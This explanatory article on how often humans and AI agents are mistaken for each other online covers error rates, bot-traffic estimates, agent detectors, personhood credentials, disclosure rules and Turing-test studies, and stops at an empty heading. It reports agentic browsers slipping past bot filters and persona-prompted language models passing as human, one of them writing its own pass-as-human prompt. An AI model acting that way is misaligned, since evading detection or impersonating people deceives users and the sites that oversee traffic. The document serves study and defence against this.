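# How often humans and AI agents are mistaken for each other online

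## The two kinds of mistake and how they are measured

People, platforms and websites constantly judge whether they are dealing with a human or a machine online, for example when a shop's software decides whether to let a visitor check out, or when a reader decides whether an angry reply deserves an answer. These judgements are sometimes wrong, and they have become harder as AI agents have spread. AI agents are systems built on a language model that act online by themselves, for instance by chatting, posting, browsing or buying. The older term "bot" is broader and covers any automated account or program, including simple scripts that use no language model.

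Mistaking a human for a machine is a false positive, and mistaking a machine for a human is a false negative. "Positive" here means "judged to be a machine". Some researchers treat "human" as the positive result, which swaps the two names.

| | Judged to be a machine | Judged to be a human |
|---|---|---|
| **Really a machine** | True positive: a bot or agent caught | False negative: a bot or agent taken for a person |
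| **Really a human** | False positive: a person taken for a bot | True negative: a person recognised as one |

The false positive rate is the share of all humans the judge mistakes for machines. The false negative rate is the share of all machines that pass as human. Recall is the share of machines caught, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%.

Precision is the share of those judged to be machines that really are machines. A site owner looking at a list of blocked visitors needs this number, but it can't be calculated from error rates alone because it also depends on the base rate, the share of machines among everyone being judged.

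Most automated classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as "machine". Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, gives requests a bot score from 1 to 99. Its *Glossary* labels scores of 1 to 29 "likely automated" and 30 to 99 "likely human". If a site that blocks everything below 30 blocked everything below 50 instead, it would probably catch more bots, but it would also turn away more people. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence or a better classifier.

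### Why the base rate matters so much

Suppose 100,000 visitors arrive at a site whose classifier catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of humans. The table shows the results when agents are rare and when they make up half the visitors.

| | 1% are agents | 50% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents among the visitors | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Humans among the visitors | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Agents flagged | 950 | 47,500 |
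| Humans flagged | 1,980 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 32% | 98% |
| Agents let through | 50 | 2,500 |
| Humans let through | 97,020 | 49,000 |
| Agents among those let through | 0.05% | 4.9% |

Both columns use the same classifier. When agents are rare, two out of three flagged visitors are people, because the 2% of people wrongly flagged outnumber the 95% of agents caught. When agents are common, a flag is almost always right, but nearly one in twenty of the visitors let through is an agent. A site that treats everyone let through as human can safely ignore the resulting errors when agents are rare, but not when they are common.

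With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The calculation is easier with odds. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a visitor is an agent by 95/2, or 47.5. If 1% of visitors are agents, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 47.5:99, which gives the 32% precision in the table. Precision is one half when about 2.1% of visitors are agents, and below that share most flagged visitors are human. To reach 90% precision with agents at 1%, the site would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1% without losing recall.

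Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when agents are rare. If 1% of visitors are agents, the classifier is right 98% of the time. Labeling every visitor human would be right 99% of the time without detecting a single agent.

High recall can be equally uninformative, because a classifier that labels every session "agent" catches every agent. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained thousands of small classifiers to find out how few behavioural measurements are needed to detect an agent in a browser. One classifier, which used only the straightness of the cursor's path, labelled every session "agent". Its precision was 33%, the share of agents in a test set with equal numbers of humans, bots and agents. On a site where 1% of sessions came from agents, its precision would be 1%.

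### Conversation partners, accounts, sessions and texts

The evidence available for telling humans and AI agents apart depends on whether one is judging a conversation partner, an account, a browser session or a text. In a chat, one can ask follow-up questions. A social media account has a profile and perhaps years of timestamped posts. A website has to classify a session quickly, using the browser fingerprint (technical properties such as screen size, fonts and operating system) and the behavioural fingerprint (the pattern of typing, scrolling and mouse movement). With a text, the words may be the only evidence.

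So an error rate for one of these is little guide to another. Choudhary and colleagues found that the signal identifying agents came from Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser from a program. Playwright does not produce the stream of small pointer and wheel movements that a physical mouse does. A detector can use that absence to pick out agents in a browser, but not to tell whether a human or an agent wrote an email.

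The correct label can depend on whether the text, the account or the session is being judged. If someone logs in to their own account and pastes in a comment that a chatbot wrote, the account and session are human but the text is machine-generated. Someone else might write a comment and have an agent post it, which makes the text human and the session automated. In either case, a text detector and a session detector could give opposite results and both be correct.

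### How much of the web is automated

Nobody has a good general figure for the base rate. The figure that gets the most attention is for web requests, the messages a browser or program sends to fetch something from a site. On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans. NBC News reported it the next day ("Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows", listed on Cloudflare's *Recent news* page). *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the automated share of webpage requests at 57.5%. On 30 September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still attributed more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network to automation, with AI agents the fastest-growing part.

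Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so these samples are large. But they all come from one company, which sells tools for managing bots. More importantly, they do not count AI agents separately. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Human*, the public tracker that Prince cited, defines bot traffic as any non-human internet traffic, which includes search engine crawlers, scrapers and programs that check whether a site is up.

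When bots first overtook human traffic depends on who is counting and what they count. Search Engine Journal reported from Cloudflare's data that on 2 December 2025 humans made 47% of requests for HTML (the main document of a webpage) and bots unconnected with AI made 44%. Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training, accounted for 4.5%, slightly more than all other AI bots combined. By that count, humans were already in the minority six months before Prince's announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) says ordinary bots overtook human traffic more than a decade ago, and quotes Prince calling the data "a bit messy". Osmonbekov reports that Thales, a French technology group that sells security services, dates the crossing to 2023 and puts bots' present share at 53%.

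Even within Cloudflare's own data, the share of traffic attributed to bots depends on which requests are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare Radar, found that bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. The 57.5% figure covers only requests for webpages. Cloudflare Radar's *2025 Year in Review* likewise restricted its breakdown of humans and bots to HTML. A person's browser fetches a page and then its images, scripts and style sheets, whereas AI agents often fetch the raw data without rendering the page, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains. This probably accounts for most of the gap between the two percentages, which would be consistent if a human page view triggered about two and a half times as many requests as an automated one.

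Neither percentage is a share of visitors. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) repeats Prince's example that a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an agent doing the same job might visit 5,000. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 shoppers visit five sites each and the other ten send agents to 5,000 sites each, with one page request per site. The people make 4,950 requests and the agents make 50,000, so agents account for 91% of the requests while working for 1% of the shoppers. The actual ratio may be far less extreme. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, research engineer Sandi Besen estimates that one query to a research agent sets off about 20 searches, which would still distort any attempt to count people by their requests.

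Requests are even less informative about accounts or texts. A search crawler can load a million pages without opening an account or writing a comment, so the 57.5% figure does not show that most members of a social network are bots. Figures by location can also mislead. More than 90% of requests from Gibraltar came from machines at the time of Prince's announcement, but Thubron attributes such extremes mainly to where companies host servers and how traffic is routed.

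A more awkward difficulty is that the automated share is itself the output of a classifier. In the worked example with 1% agents, the site flags 2,930 of its 100,000 visitors. If the site published that as its estimate, it would report 2.9% agents, nearly three times the true share. Agents that behave like people, by contrast, lower the estimate. Osmonbekov notes that detection systems can count only self-declared automated traffic and traffic that matches a known signature, and that agentic browsers routinely get past the filters.

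A change in how traffic is classified can also look like a change in the amount of bot traffic. TechnologyChecker found that the bot share of all requests averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6% for the rest of the month. The share jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had begun to classify more traffic as automated, which seems more likely than bot activity suddenly changing in all three countries at once.

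### Why the mistakes are hard to count

Knowing the classifier's two error rates makes it possible to correct a biased count. Measuring those rates requires the ground truth, meaning the right answer for each case, which hardly anyone has outside experiments. A person blocked by mistake may simply leave, and an agent that gets through looks like any other customer in the site's records.

Sites do keep some indirect evidence. Cloudflare's glossary defines a "challenge solve rate" as the percentage of issued challenges that visitors solved. One kind of challenge is a CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle or hidden check meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines. But a low solve rate may mean either that the challenge stopped many bots or that it drove away many people. A high one may mean that the visitors were human or that bots have learned to solve the puzzle.

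Experimenters get round this by supplying the humans and the machines themselves. Choudhary and colleagues took their human sessions from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs. They recorded 1,025 agent sessions by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, drive a Chrome browser through ten tasks such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia. Because real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to obtain in quantity, they generated 5,000 artificial samples of conventional bot behaviour from statistical distributions, some of which they deliberately made overlap with human behaviour.

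This gives exact answers, but only about a small, artificial setting. Someone concentrating on a puzzle may well move a mouse differently from someone idly scrolling through a shop, and one model using one automation tool does not represent every agent. Precision also depends on the equal class sizes. A version of their detector with a separate class for agents and only two behavioural measurements caught all the agents with a precision of 0.994. If its error rates stayed the same on a site where 1% of sessions came from agents, precision would fall to roughly three-quarters. That estimate is fragile, because each class had only about 154 test sessions and the 0.994 reflects a single wrongly flagged session.

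Tests of human judges have a different weakness. In one common form of the Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and must say which is which, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The format fixes the base rate at one half, and the judge knows that a machine is present and spends the whole conversation looking for it. Every wrong verdict also combines both kinds of mistake, because a judge who picks the machine as the human also labels the human a machine.

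Ordinary life has none of these features. Nobody announces that one of two correspondents is artificial, most people are not looking for bots, and they can answer "I don't know" or "I don't care." A forced choice fairly measures whether people can tell humans from AI, but not how readily they call strangers bots, because even the most suspicious judge has to name one of the pair as human. In a comment thread, where people pay less attention, the false negative rate could therefore be higher than in the laboratory, while the false positive rate could be higher or lower.

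Sometimes the truth itself is mixed. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* lists some everyday cases: an executive whose browser summarises the news, an enthusiast who automates the purchase of concert tickets that go on sale at night, a visually impaired person using a screen reader, and an employee whose company routes all staff traffic through a proxy. The employee and the screen-reader user are plainly human, even if their traffic looks odd. The ticket buyer is harder to classify. Cloudflare sees "no meaningful difference" between an AI assistant that books the tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. Yet its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) gives site owners a separate "Agent" category, for automated activity carried out in real time on a person's behalf, and lets them block it. Both positions make sense, since the first concerns whose wishes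 the traffic serves and the second concerns what is operating the browser.

Whether people who browse through an AI assistant count as human or machine can affect an evaluation's results more than anything else. Suppose that on the earlier site, with 1,000 agents among 100,000 visitors, 2,000 of the other 99,000 are people whose browser assistant clicks for them. The classifier flags all 2,000, along with 2% of the other 97,000 humans and, as before, 950 of the 1,000 agents, which makes 4,890 flags. If the assisted visitors count as human, precision is 19% and the false positive rate is about 4%. If they count as machines, the same 4,890 flags give a precision of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%.

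Texts raise the same problem, with more intermediate cases. A person may ask a model to correct the spelling, rewrite a clumsy paragraph, or produce the whole post from a one-line instruction, and then edit the result. If a detector must label each of these texts "human" or "machine", whether a label is a mistake depends on how much of the writing a person has to do to count as the author.

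## Four views on what to do about the mistakes

Websites and lawmakers have to decide how to treat humans and machines without knowing how often they mistake one for the other. Some researchers think better detectors would solve most of the problem. Others want people to carry proof that they are human, or machines to declare themselves. Cloudflare, whose business includes telling bots from people, argued in April 2026 that websites should mostly stop asking whether a visitor is a bot or a person.

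### Improve detection

Researchers who study browser and behavioural fingerprints argue that AI agents leave measurable traces, and that detectors miss them because of how the detectors were built and trained. A conventional detector has two labels, "human" and "bot". Choudhary and colleagues argue that a browsing agent (an AI agent that operates websites through a real web browser) fits neither, since it adapts to what is on the page instead of following a script. They trained four classifiers to tell humans from bots and then gave them agent sessions. Three of the four mistook between 30% and 39% of the agents for humans. When the team trained new classifiers with examples of agents and a third label, "agent", no agent passed as human.

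The three-label classifiers in this comparison had a new label, but they had also seen agents during training, which the two-label ones had not. Choudhary and colleagues accept that a two-label detector trained to call agents bots would do so. The old detectors may therefore have failed mainly because they lacked examples, which anyone can collect by running an agent and recording it. The third label is still useful because, as *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) explains, a site owner may want to block crawlers that gather training data while allowing some uses of agents.

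Detection may also be durable. The signal comes from the automation software, so a more capable language model would not remove it. When Choudhary and colleagues replayed recordings of real human mouse movements through that software, their detector still caught every session. They did not test agents that send input through the operating system or imitate a physical mouse, and they think detecting those would probably require other methods.

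Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found similar traces in seven browsing agents. The pointers jumped straight to whatever the agents clicked, and no agent typed with the long, irregular pauses of a person. Wang and colleagues also argue that sites can't rely on agents to identify themselves, because doing so is voluntary. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven, Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because the agent identifies itself. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) examines whether an agent's actions reveal which language model it uses.

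Wang and colleagues do not expect this advantage to last without effort. They tested agents that were not trying to hide, and they predict an arms race in which the traces may weaken as agents imitate people better. Someone would have to keep collecting new examples and retraining the detector. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that reliable passive detection generally needs large and varied datasets, which may favour companies that handle a lot of web traffic. A small site would probably have to rent its detector from one of them.

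### Prove the human

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, think ordinary people will lose the arms race between AI agents and the tools that detect them. A behavioural detector can only use differences between how people and AI systems act. As those differences shrink, a site that keeps agents out has to restrict more people too. If the two groups' scores overlapped completely, a threshold that stopped 90% of agents would also stop 90% of people. AI is also getting cheaper, so anyone running deceptive accounts can run more of them.

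They also consider the other common checks inadequate. Charging for accounts burdens poorer users and does little to deter profitable fraud. AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence, and a genuine one reveals more personal information than the site needs. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to acquire in bulk. Detectors of AI-generated content miss accounts that only like and repost what real people wrote, even if one person controls a thousand of them.

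Their alternative relies on two things that, in 2024, they said AI systems could not do: pass as a person in the physical world and break state-of-the-art cryptography. "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", one of the proposal's co-authors told MIT News, meaning the offices that issue driving licences in many American states. An issuer such as a government would check that someone is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials, then give them a personhood credential, a digital proof that they are a real person that does not reveal who they are. The cryptographic part of the argument holds only while nobody finds an efficient way to solve the mathematical problems behind the chosen scheme. Issuers would need a way to replace a scheme that failed.

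Adler and colleagues want to use credentials to limit the scale of deception. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account for each, a person can open at most five accounts. A credential does not show that a person is at the keyboard, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating account to an AI agent and use it for a scam. They would also let people use credentials to vouch for their agents, so that a site could tell that a real person had sent one.

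Adler and colleagues fear that institutions overwhelmed by deceptive AI accounts will demand legal identification, which could link a person's name to a complete record of what they do online. Institutions could ask for the proposed credentials instead, which would be less intrusive. Nouran Soliman, a co-author, told MIT News that services could make the credentials optional.

### Make the machine declare itself

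Humans would not have to prove that they are human if machines had to identify themselves. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a law that would require designers to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and would require each system to identify itself at the start of every interaction. The title refers to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. The proposal is an early example of a disclosure rule, a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

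Walsh worried that people would obey a machine impersonating someone they trust, overestimate what it could do, or fall in love with it. Fairness was another concern. A poker program never tires and calculates odds accurately, so Walsh suspected that most human players would want to know if they faced one. The duty would also apply between machines, so if someone sent an agent to negotiate the price of a car, the dealer's bot would not be allowed to pretend to be human.

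Walsh also describes making the opposite mistake. When a friend asked how a self-service checkout recognised different fruit, Walsh guessed that it used a classification algorithm. The friend pointed out a CCTV display behind them, where a human operator was classifying the fruit. Walsh could have inferred from the lack of a label that a person was at work, but only if every machine carried one.

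The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Walsh accepted. A machine that passes as human might improve interactive fiction and, more controversially, be a better companion for an elderly person. Walsh also thought that society might repeal the law once AI systems became normal, as Britain dropped the red flag in 1896. AI agents are now common, so there is less reason to warn people about an unfamiliar technology, but the concerns about fairness and emotional attachment remain because they never depended on AI being rare.

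Engineers are working on a technical counterpart for websites. The *Web Bot Auth* working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on what is in effect an agent identification scheme, a technical way for an AI agent to prove what it is or who runs it. The group's charter also covers search crawlers and archivers. One draft under discussion there, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), would have automated programs sign their requests cryptographically so that a site could verify who sent them.

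Honest operators have good reasons to want signatures for their bots. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that sites mostly recognise a bot by its IP address, the number that identifies its connection to the internet. A bot that changes address loses its reputation, and one that shares an address may suffer for somebody else's behaviour. Anyone can also copy the name a well-behaved bot uses. A signature would stay with the bot when its address changed and be much harder to copy.

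However, the lack of a signature doesn't show that a visitor is human. The IETF charter explicitly excludes techniques for distinguishing bots that don't take part from visitors that aren't bots. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes how sites could put pressure on operators who don't take part by looking for bot-like behaviour and restricting any visitor who shows it unless they authenticate. The scheme then needs a detector to give reluctant operators a reason to sign, and a person whom the detector wrongly flags has no bot signature to offer.

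Some participants also worry about what sites would do with the power to identify bots. Nottingham reports fears that every bot might eventually have to authenticate, which would make new ones harder to introduce, and that sites might shut out accessibility tools or agents that people use to read content as they wish. (Nottingham wrote the draft as an individual, and it expired in October 2026 without any formal standing at the IETF.)

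Rescorla and Barnes propose a compromise, a credential that shows the site only that a bot belongs to a group some organisation has vetted. The site could limit how many requests each bot makes, but it could not use the credential to ban a particular bot or audit what that bot did. *Proof-of-Agentness* instead covers how to verify that an automated visitor is an AI agent and not an ordinary bot.

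### Stop asking the question

In *Moving past bots vs. humans*, written for Cloudflare, Thibault Meunier, who also co-wrote the signature draft, argues that "human detection" detects the patterns people produce when they use a keyboard, a screen and a browser. Many people now reach websites through AI assistants or company proxies, so an unusual pattern is weaker evidence that no person is behind the visit.

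The second step is that site owners want to identify attacks and advertising fraud, and to know whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify the load it creates. Finding out whether a visitor is human does not settle these questions, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200 has to refuse some, whoever sent them. Nottingham makes the same point about excessive traffic, and calls "bot vs. human" probably "an unhelpful binary".

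Third, a site can observe only part of what a visitor is doing. It receives a request and some technical clues, which don't show whether one person will read the page or a model will be trained on it. Sites can collect more clues, but advertisers can use the same clues to track people. Detection can therefore reduce people's privacy even when it classifies them correctly.

Cloudflare would divide traffic by how much anonymity it needs. Search engines and cloud platforms make huge numbers of requests from known sources and can sign them. People, and the AI assistants acting for them, make relatively few requests each and need to remain anonymous, which makes it hard to hold them responsible for abuse. Cloudflare claims that an access system can have any two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, but not all three.

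| Properties kept | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | A blocked visitor can return with a new account and a clean reputation | The web by default |
| Decentralised and accountable | Visitors reveal their activity to a third party | "Log in with" buttons |
| Anonymous and accountable | Somebody probably has to set rules and enforce them | No widely deployed system; the closest precedent is the certificate system that holds websites accountable |

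This is a rule of thumb, because Cloudflare does not define the three properties precisely enough to prove that they conflict. Its own plans are also hard to reconcile with the claim. It calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, wants anonymity and accountability as well, and admits that "we don't yet know fully how to build it". Most plausibly, it hopes for enough of each, with several competing issuers of credentials and no single gatekeeper. Adler and colleagues propose a similar compromise, in which many issuers each give a person at most one credential.

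Cloudflare wants visitors to prove something about their behaviour instead of their identity. Since 2019 it has accepted tokens showing that a visitor passed an earlier check, without linking that visitor's separate visits, and it now handles billions of these tokens a day. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed using the same general approach to limit how many requests agents make. If a visitor receives 100 of the existing tokens and starts misbehaving after a session or two, nobody can cancel the rest. Newer designs would let visitors show that they have a good history with a site without saying who they are. But an existing token may show only that its holder once solved a CAPTCHA, in which case the issuer still has to tell humans from bots when it hands out the token.

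Cloudflare warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A site that now asks visitors to solve a CAPTCHA could later require an Apple or Google account, or a manufacturer's attestation of the visitor's device, which would exclude people with older devices. Researchers are already designing credentials that prove more than personhood. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to support proofs that someone is real, unique and "reputable", optionally with details such as age or institutional affiliation. Sites wouldn't have to ask for the optional details, but they could demand them more easily once visitors can prove them.

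Cloudflare would build the technology anyway, because sites already block shared proxies and increasingly require people to identify themselves. It expects more sites to put their content behind a login if nothing changes. An explicit request for a proof at least shows visitors what a site is asking for, whereas fingerprinting is hidden from them. Cloudflare says the work should stop if it would prevent anyone, anywhere, from building their own device and browser, running any operating system and still getting access to the web.

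### When it matters that a person is there

Judging conduct works best when the problem is something a visitor does to a site, but it works badly when the harm comes from how many well-behaved visitors there appear to be. Someone can submit 10,000 comments to a public consultation from 10,000 accounts and keep every one polite, relevant and within the site's rate limit. Adler and colleagues cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments sent to a 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally.

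Surveys are supposed to measure what people think, so any answer an agent makes up is worthless, however well the agent behaves. In friendship and dating, and often in debate, people care who they are talking to as well as what is said. Soliman told MIT News that people who want to deal only with verified people online have no reasonable way to do so. There are exceptions. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023), which discusses when it should be easy to find out whether one is dealing with a human, suggests that a performance built around that puzzle may be a reason to hide the answer.

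These examples show that Cloudflare's argument has limits, but they don't all favour the same alternative. In a vote, it matters most that each person counts once, and a credential could help with that even if the voter had an assistant fill in the form. In a conversation with a friend, the friend has to be present, which a credential can't guarantee.

Some websites also have ordinary business reasons to know whether their visitors are human. Advertisers pay for human attention, so a site worried about advertising fraud, one of Cloudflare's examples, needs some idea of whether people are seeing the ads. Nottingham adds that sites studying how their audience uses them have to separate people from bots, or the figures will be distorted.

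### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how high the two error rates are and how they will change. There is little reason to give everyone a credential if detectors can keep both rates low, but no detector can do that if agents become indistinguishable from people. The near-perfect detection that Choudhary and Wang and their colleagues report comes from controlled tests, and Adler and colleagues' pessimism is a forecast. Only repeated measurements of both error rates on new agents could show who is right.

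People also disagree about which mistake does more harm, and the answer can change what a site should do even if everyone accepts the same error rates. If turning away a customer costs a shop 20 times as much as admitting an agent, the shop should block only visitors who are more than about 95% likely to be agents. A survey company that loses 20 times as much by admitting an agent as by turning away a person should exclude anyone who is more than about 5% likely to be an agent.

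Even if AI systems can't forge credentials, relying on them might not produce fewer errors than detection. An agent can borrow a credential from a person, and a site may mistake a person without one for a machine. If 5% of a site's human visitors had no credential and the site turned them all away, its false positive rate would be 5%, compared with 2% for the classifier in the earlier worked example.

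The last dispute is whether declarations help against operators who refuse to make them. They could help indirectly, because a site would no longer have to judge the agents that identify themselves. The earlier site had 50,000 humans and 50,000 agents. If 40,000 of the agents identify themselves and the classifier still catches 95% of the other 10,000, it misses 500 instead of 2,500, and undeclared agents fall from 4.9% to 1% of the visitors it classifies as human. It still wrongly flags 1,000 humans, and with fewer agents to catch, its precision falls from 98% to 90%. These figures hold only if undeclared agents are as easy to catch as the others, which is doubtful because the operators who refuse to identify their agents include those with the most reason to hide them.

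## How often people misjudge a conversation partner

How much people need detectors, credentials and declarations depends partly on how well they can tell humans from AI without them. In text chats, they do this badly when a language model has instructions to act like a person. With voices, they are much worse at recognizing a cloned voice from a single sentence than at recognizing a machine that is trying to hold a spoken conversation.

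### The three-party Turing test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Each judge had a split screen and five minutes to chat with two strangers at once, one a person and the other a machine (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The judge then had to say which was the person, how confident they were, and why. Jones and Bergen tested 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to be judges or human partners.

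Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta, each with two prompts. In one, they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the other, they gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new people, fifteen-minute chats and GPT-5.

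| System | Persona prompt | Length of chat | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

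In five-minute chats described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human almost three times as often as they picked the real person. They picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The persona made more difference than the choice of model. Without it, judges picked GPT-4.5 half as often and did clearly better than guessing.

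### What the 73% means

Judges had to choose which of two conversation partners was human, so a judge who chose wrong mistook the AI for a person and the person for an AI. This happened in 73% of rounds with GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona. Even with ELIZA, judges took the real person for the program in 23% of the five-minute rounds.

A simple model shows how different the two rates could be for someone who talks to one stranger at a time and doesn't have to choose between two. Suppose that each partner leaves the judge with an impression of how human they seem. Impressions of real people follow a standard normal distribution, and impressions of the machine follow the same distribution shifted by $m$. In a forced choice, the machine wins if it makes the more human impression of the two, which happens with probability

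$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 73% gives an $m$ of about 0.87. Someone with a single partner has a threshold $t$ instead, and calls the partner a machine if the impression falls below it. That person wrongly doubts a share $\Phi(t)$ of humans and accepts a share $\Phi(m-t)$ of machines as human.

| System | Wins the forced choice | Passes with someone who doubts 2% of real people | Passes with someone who doubts 50% of real people |
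|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 99.8% | 81% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 59% | 99% | 63% |
| ELIZA (5 minutes) | 23% | 84% | 15% |

The last two columns are illustrations, since nobody has measured these distributions, and few people would take ELIZA for a person for long. But they show that GPT-4.5 could fool an unsuspecting person much more than 73% of the time, while the same person would hardly ever mistake a human for a machine. Extra suspicion would help people recognize ELIZA, but it could lead them to doubt real people more often than GPT-4.5. Someone wary enough to doubt half of all real people would doubt only 19% of the GPT-4.5 chats.

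### One partner, a group, or a page of comments

Tests with a single partner can measure separately how often people take bots for humans and humans for bots. The largest was *Human or Not*, an online game from 2023 that attracted more than 1.5 million players in its first month. Each player chatted with an anonymous partner for two minutes and then guessed "human" or "bot". *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so they took 40% of the bots for humans. Their accuracy with human partners must have been higher than 68%. If half the partners were bots, it was 76%, and players took the other 24% of humans for bots.

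Di Maio and colleagues moved the test into group chats. They put four participants at a time in an online room for three minutes, then asked each one to name the humans. None of the participants knew how many humans there were. The experiment involved 17 people and 19 AI participants, which all ran on fairly small open models.

The human judges had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.66. In the paper's discussion, these numbers measure how well the judges identified humans, which fits the other results better than a figure caption that labels AI as the positive class. If the discussion is correct, the judges mistook 34% of the humans for machines, and half of the participants they identified as human were machines.

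The false negative rate also depends on the mix of humans and machines. If the reported accuracy of 72% counts individual verdicts, about a quarter of the machines passed as human. This is only an estimate, because Di Maio and colleagues describe a stricter measure, in which an answer is correct only if it names every human and no machine. None of these rates is precise, because they come from 17 people, 13 of them from computing.

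In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested people who read conversations without joining them. They showed 203 participants real Reddit discussions side by side with versions that GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had written in response to the same posts. The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users but no individual personas. Participants picked the human discussion 61% of the time overall, 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3. This was another forced choice, so each wrong answer (39% of the total) mistook a human discussion for AI and an AI discussion for human.

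A Finnish test in May 2026 used ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model in these experiments. In Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), each judge sent the same typed questions to another participant and the model. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finns would do better than the Americans in earlier tests, because models have seen less Finnish than English, everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language, and many Finns use AI. The result contradicts that prediction, but it does not show that judges could only guess, because with 33 decided verdicts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The researchers also had the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

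The Finnish test also showed that by 2026, making a chatbot pass as human took little skill. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model, asked it to write a suitable prompt, and added only the limit on length. This weakens a reassuring explanation of the American results, that the earlier models could appear human but, as Bergen said, were less able to work out what that would take.

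### Evidence that people miss

Judges can fail to tell a person from an AI because their responses don't differ noticeably or because the judges miss the differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in experiments with more than 3,800 people. Each judge read a short story involving something such as a lie, irony or a misunderstanding, followed by two written responses, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Some judges had to identify the human response and others the AI response.

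Zhao and colleagues used $d'$ to measure how well people told AI from humans. A score of 0 means guessing, and higher scores are better. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when looking for the AI and 1.10 when looking for the human. Against GPT-5, those scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A $d'$ of 0.27 corresponds to being right roughly 55 to 58% of the time, depending on the conversion method.

The two tasks are logically identical, because identifying one response also identifies the other. People may still do better when looking for AI because they have a clearer idea of how a chatbot writes than of how people in general write.

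A simple statistical model using twelve features, including length, typos and punctuation, distinguished human responses from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy and from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy. GPT-5 also did far better than people when it acted as the judge, with a $d'$ of about 2 on both tasks. So GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but people missed most of the differences that remained.

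These were single responses, whereas a judge in a live chat can ask follow-up questions. A model told to imitate a person would probably also leave fewer of these traces.

### The cues people use

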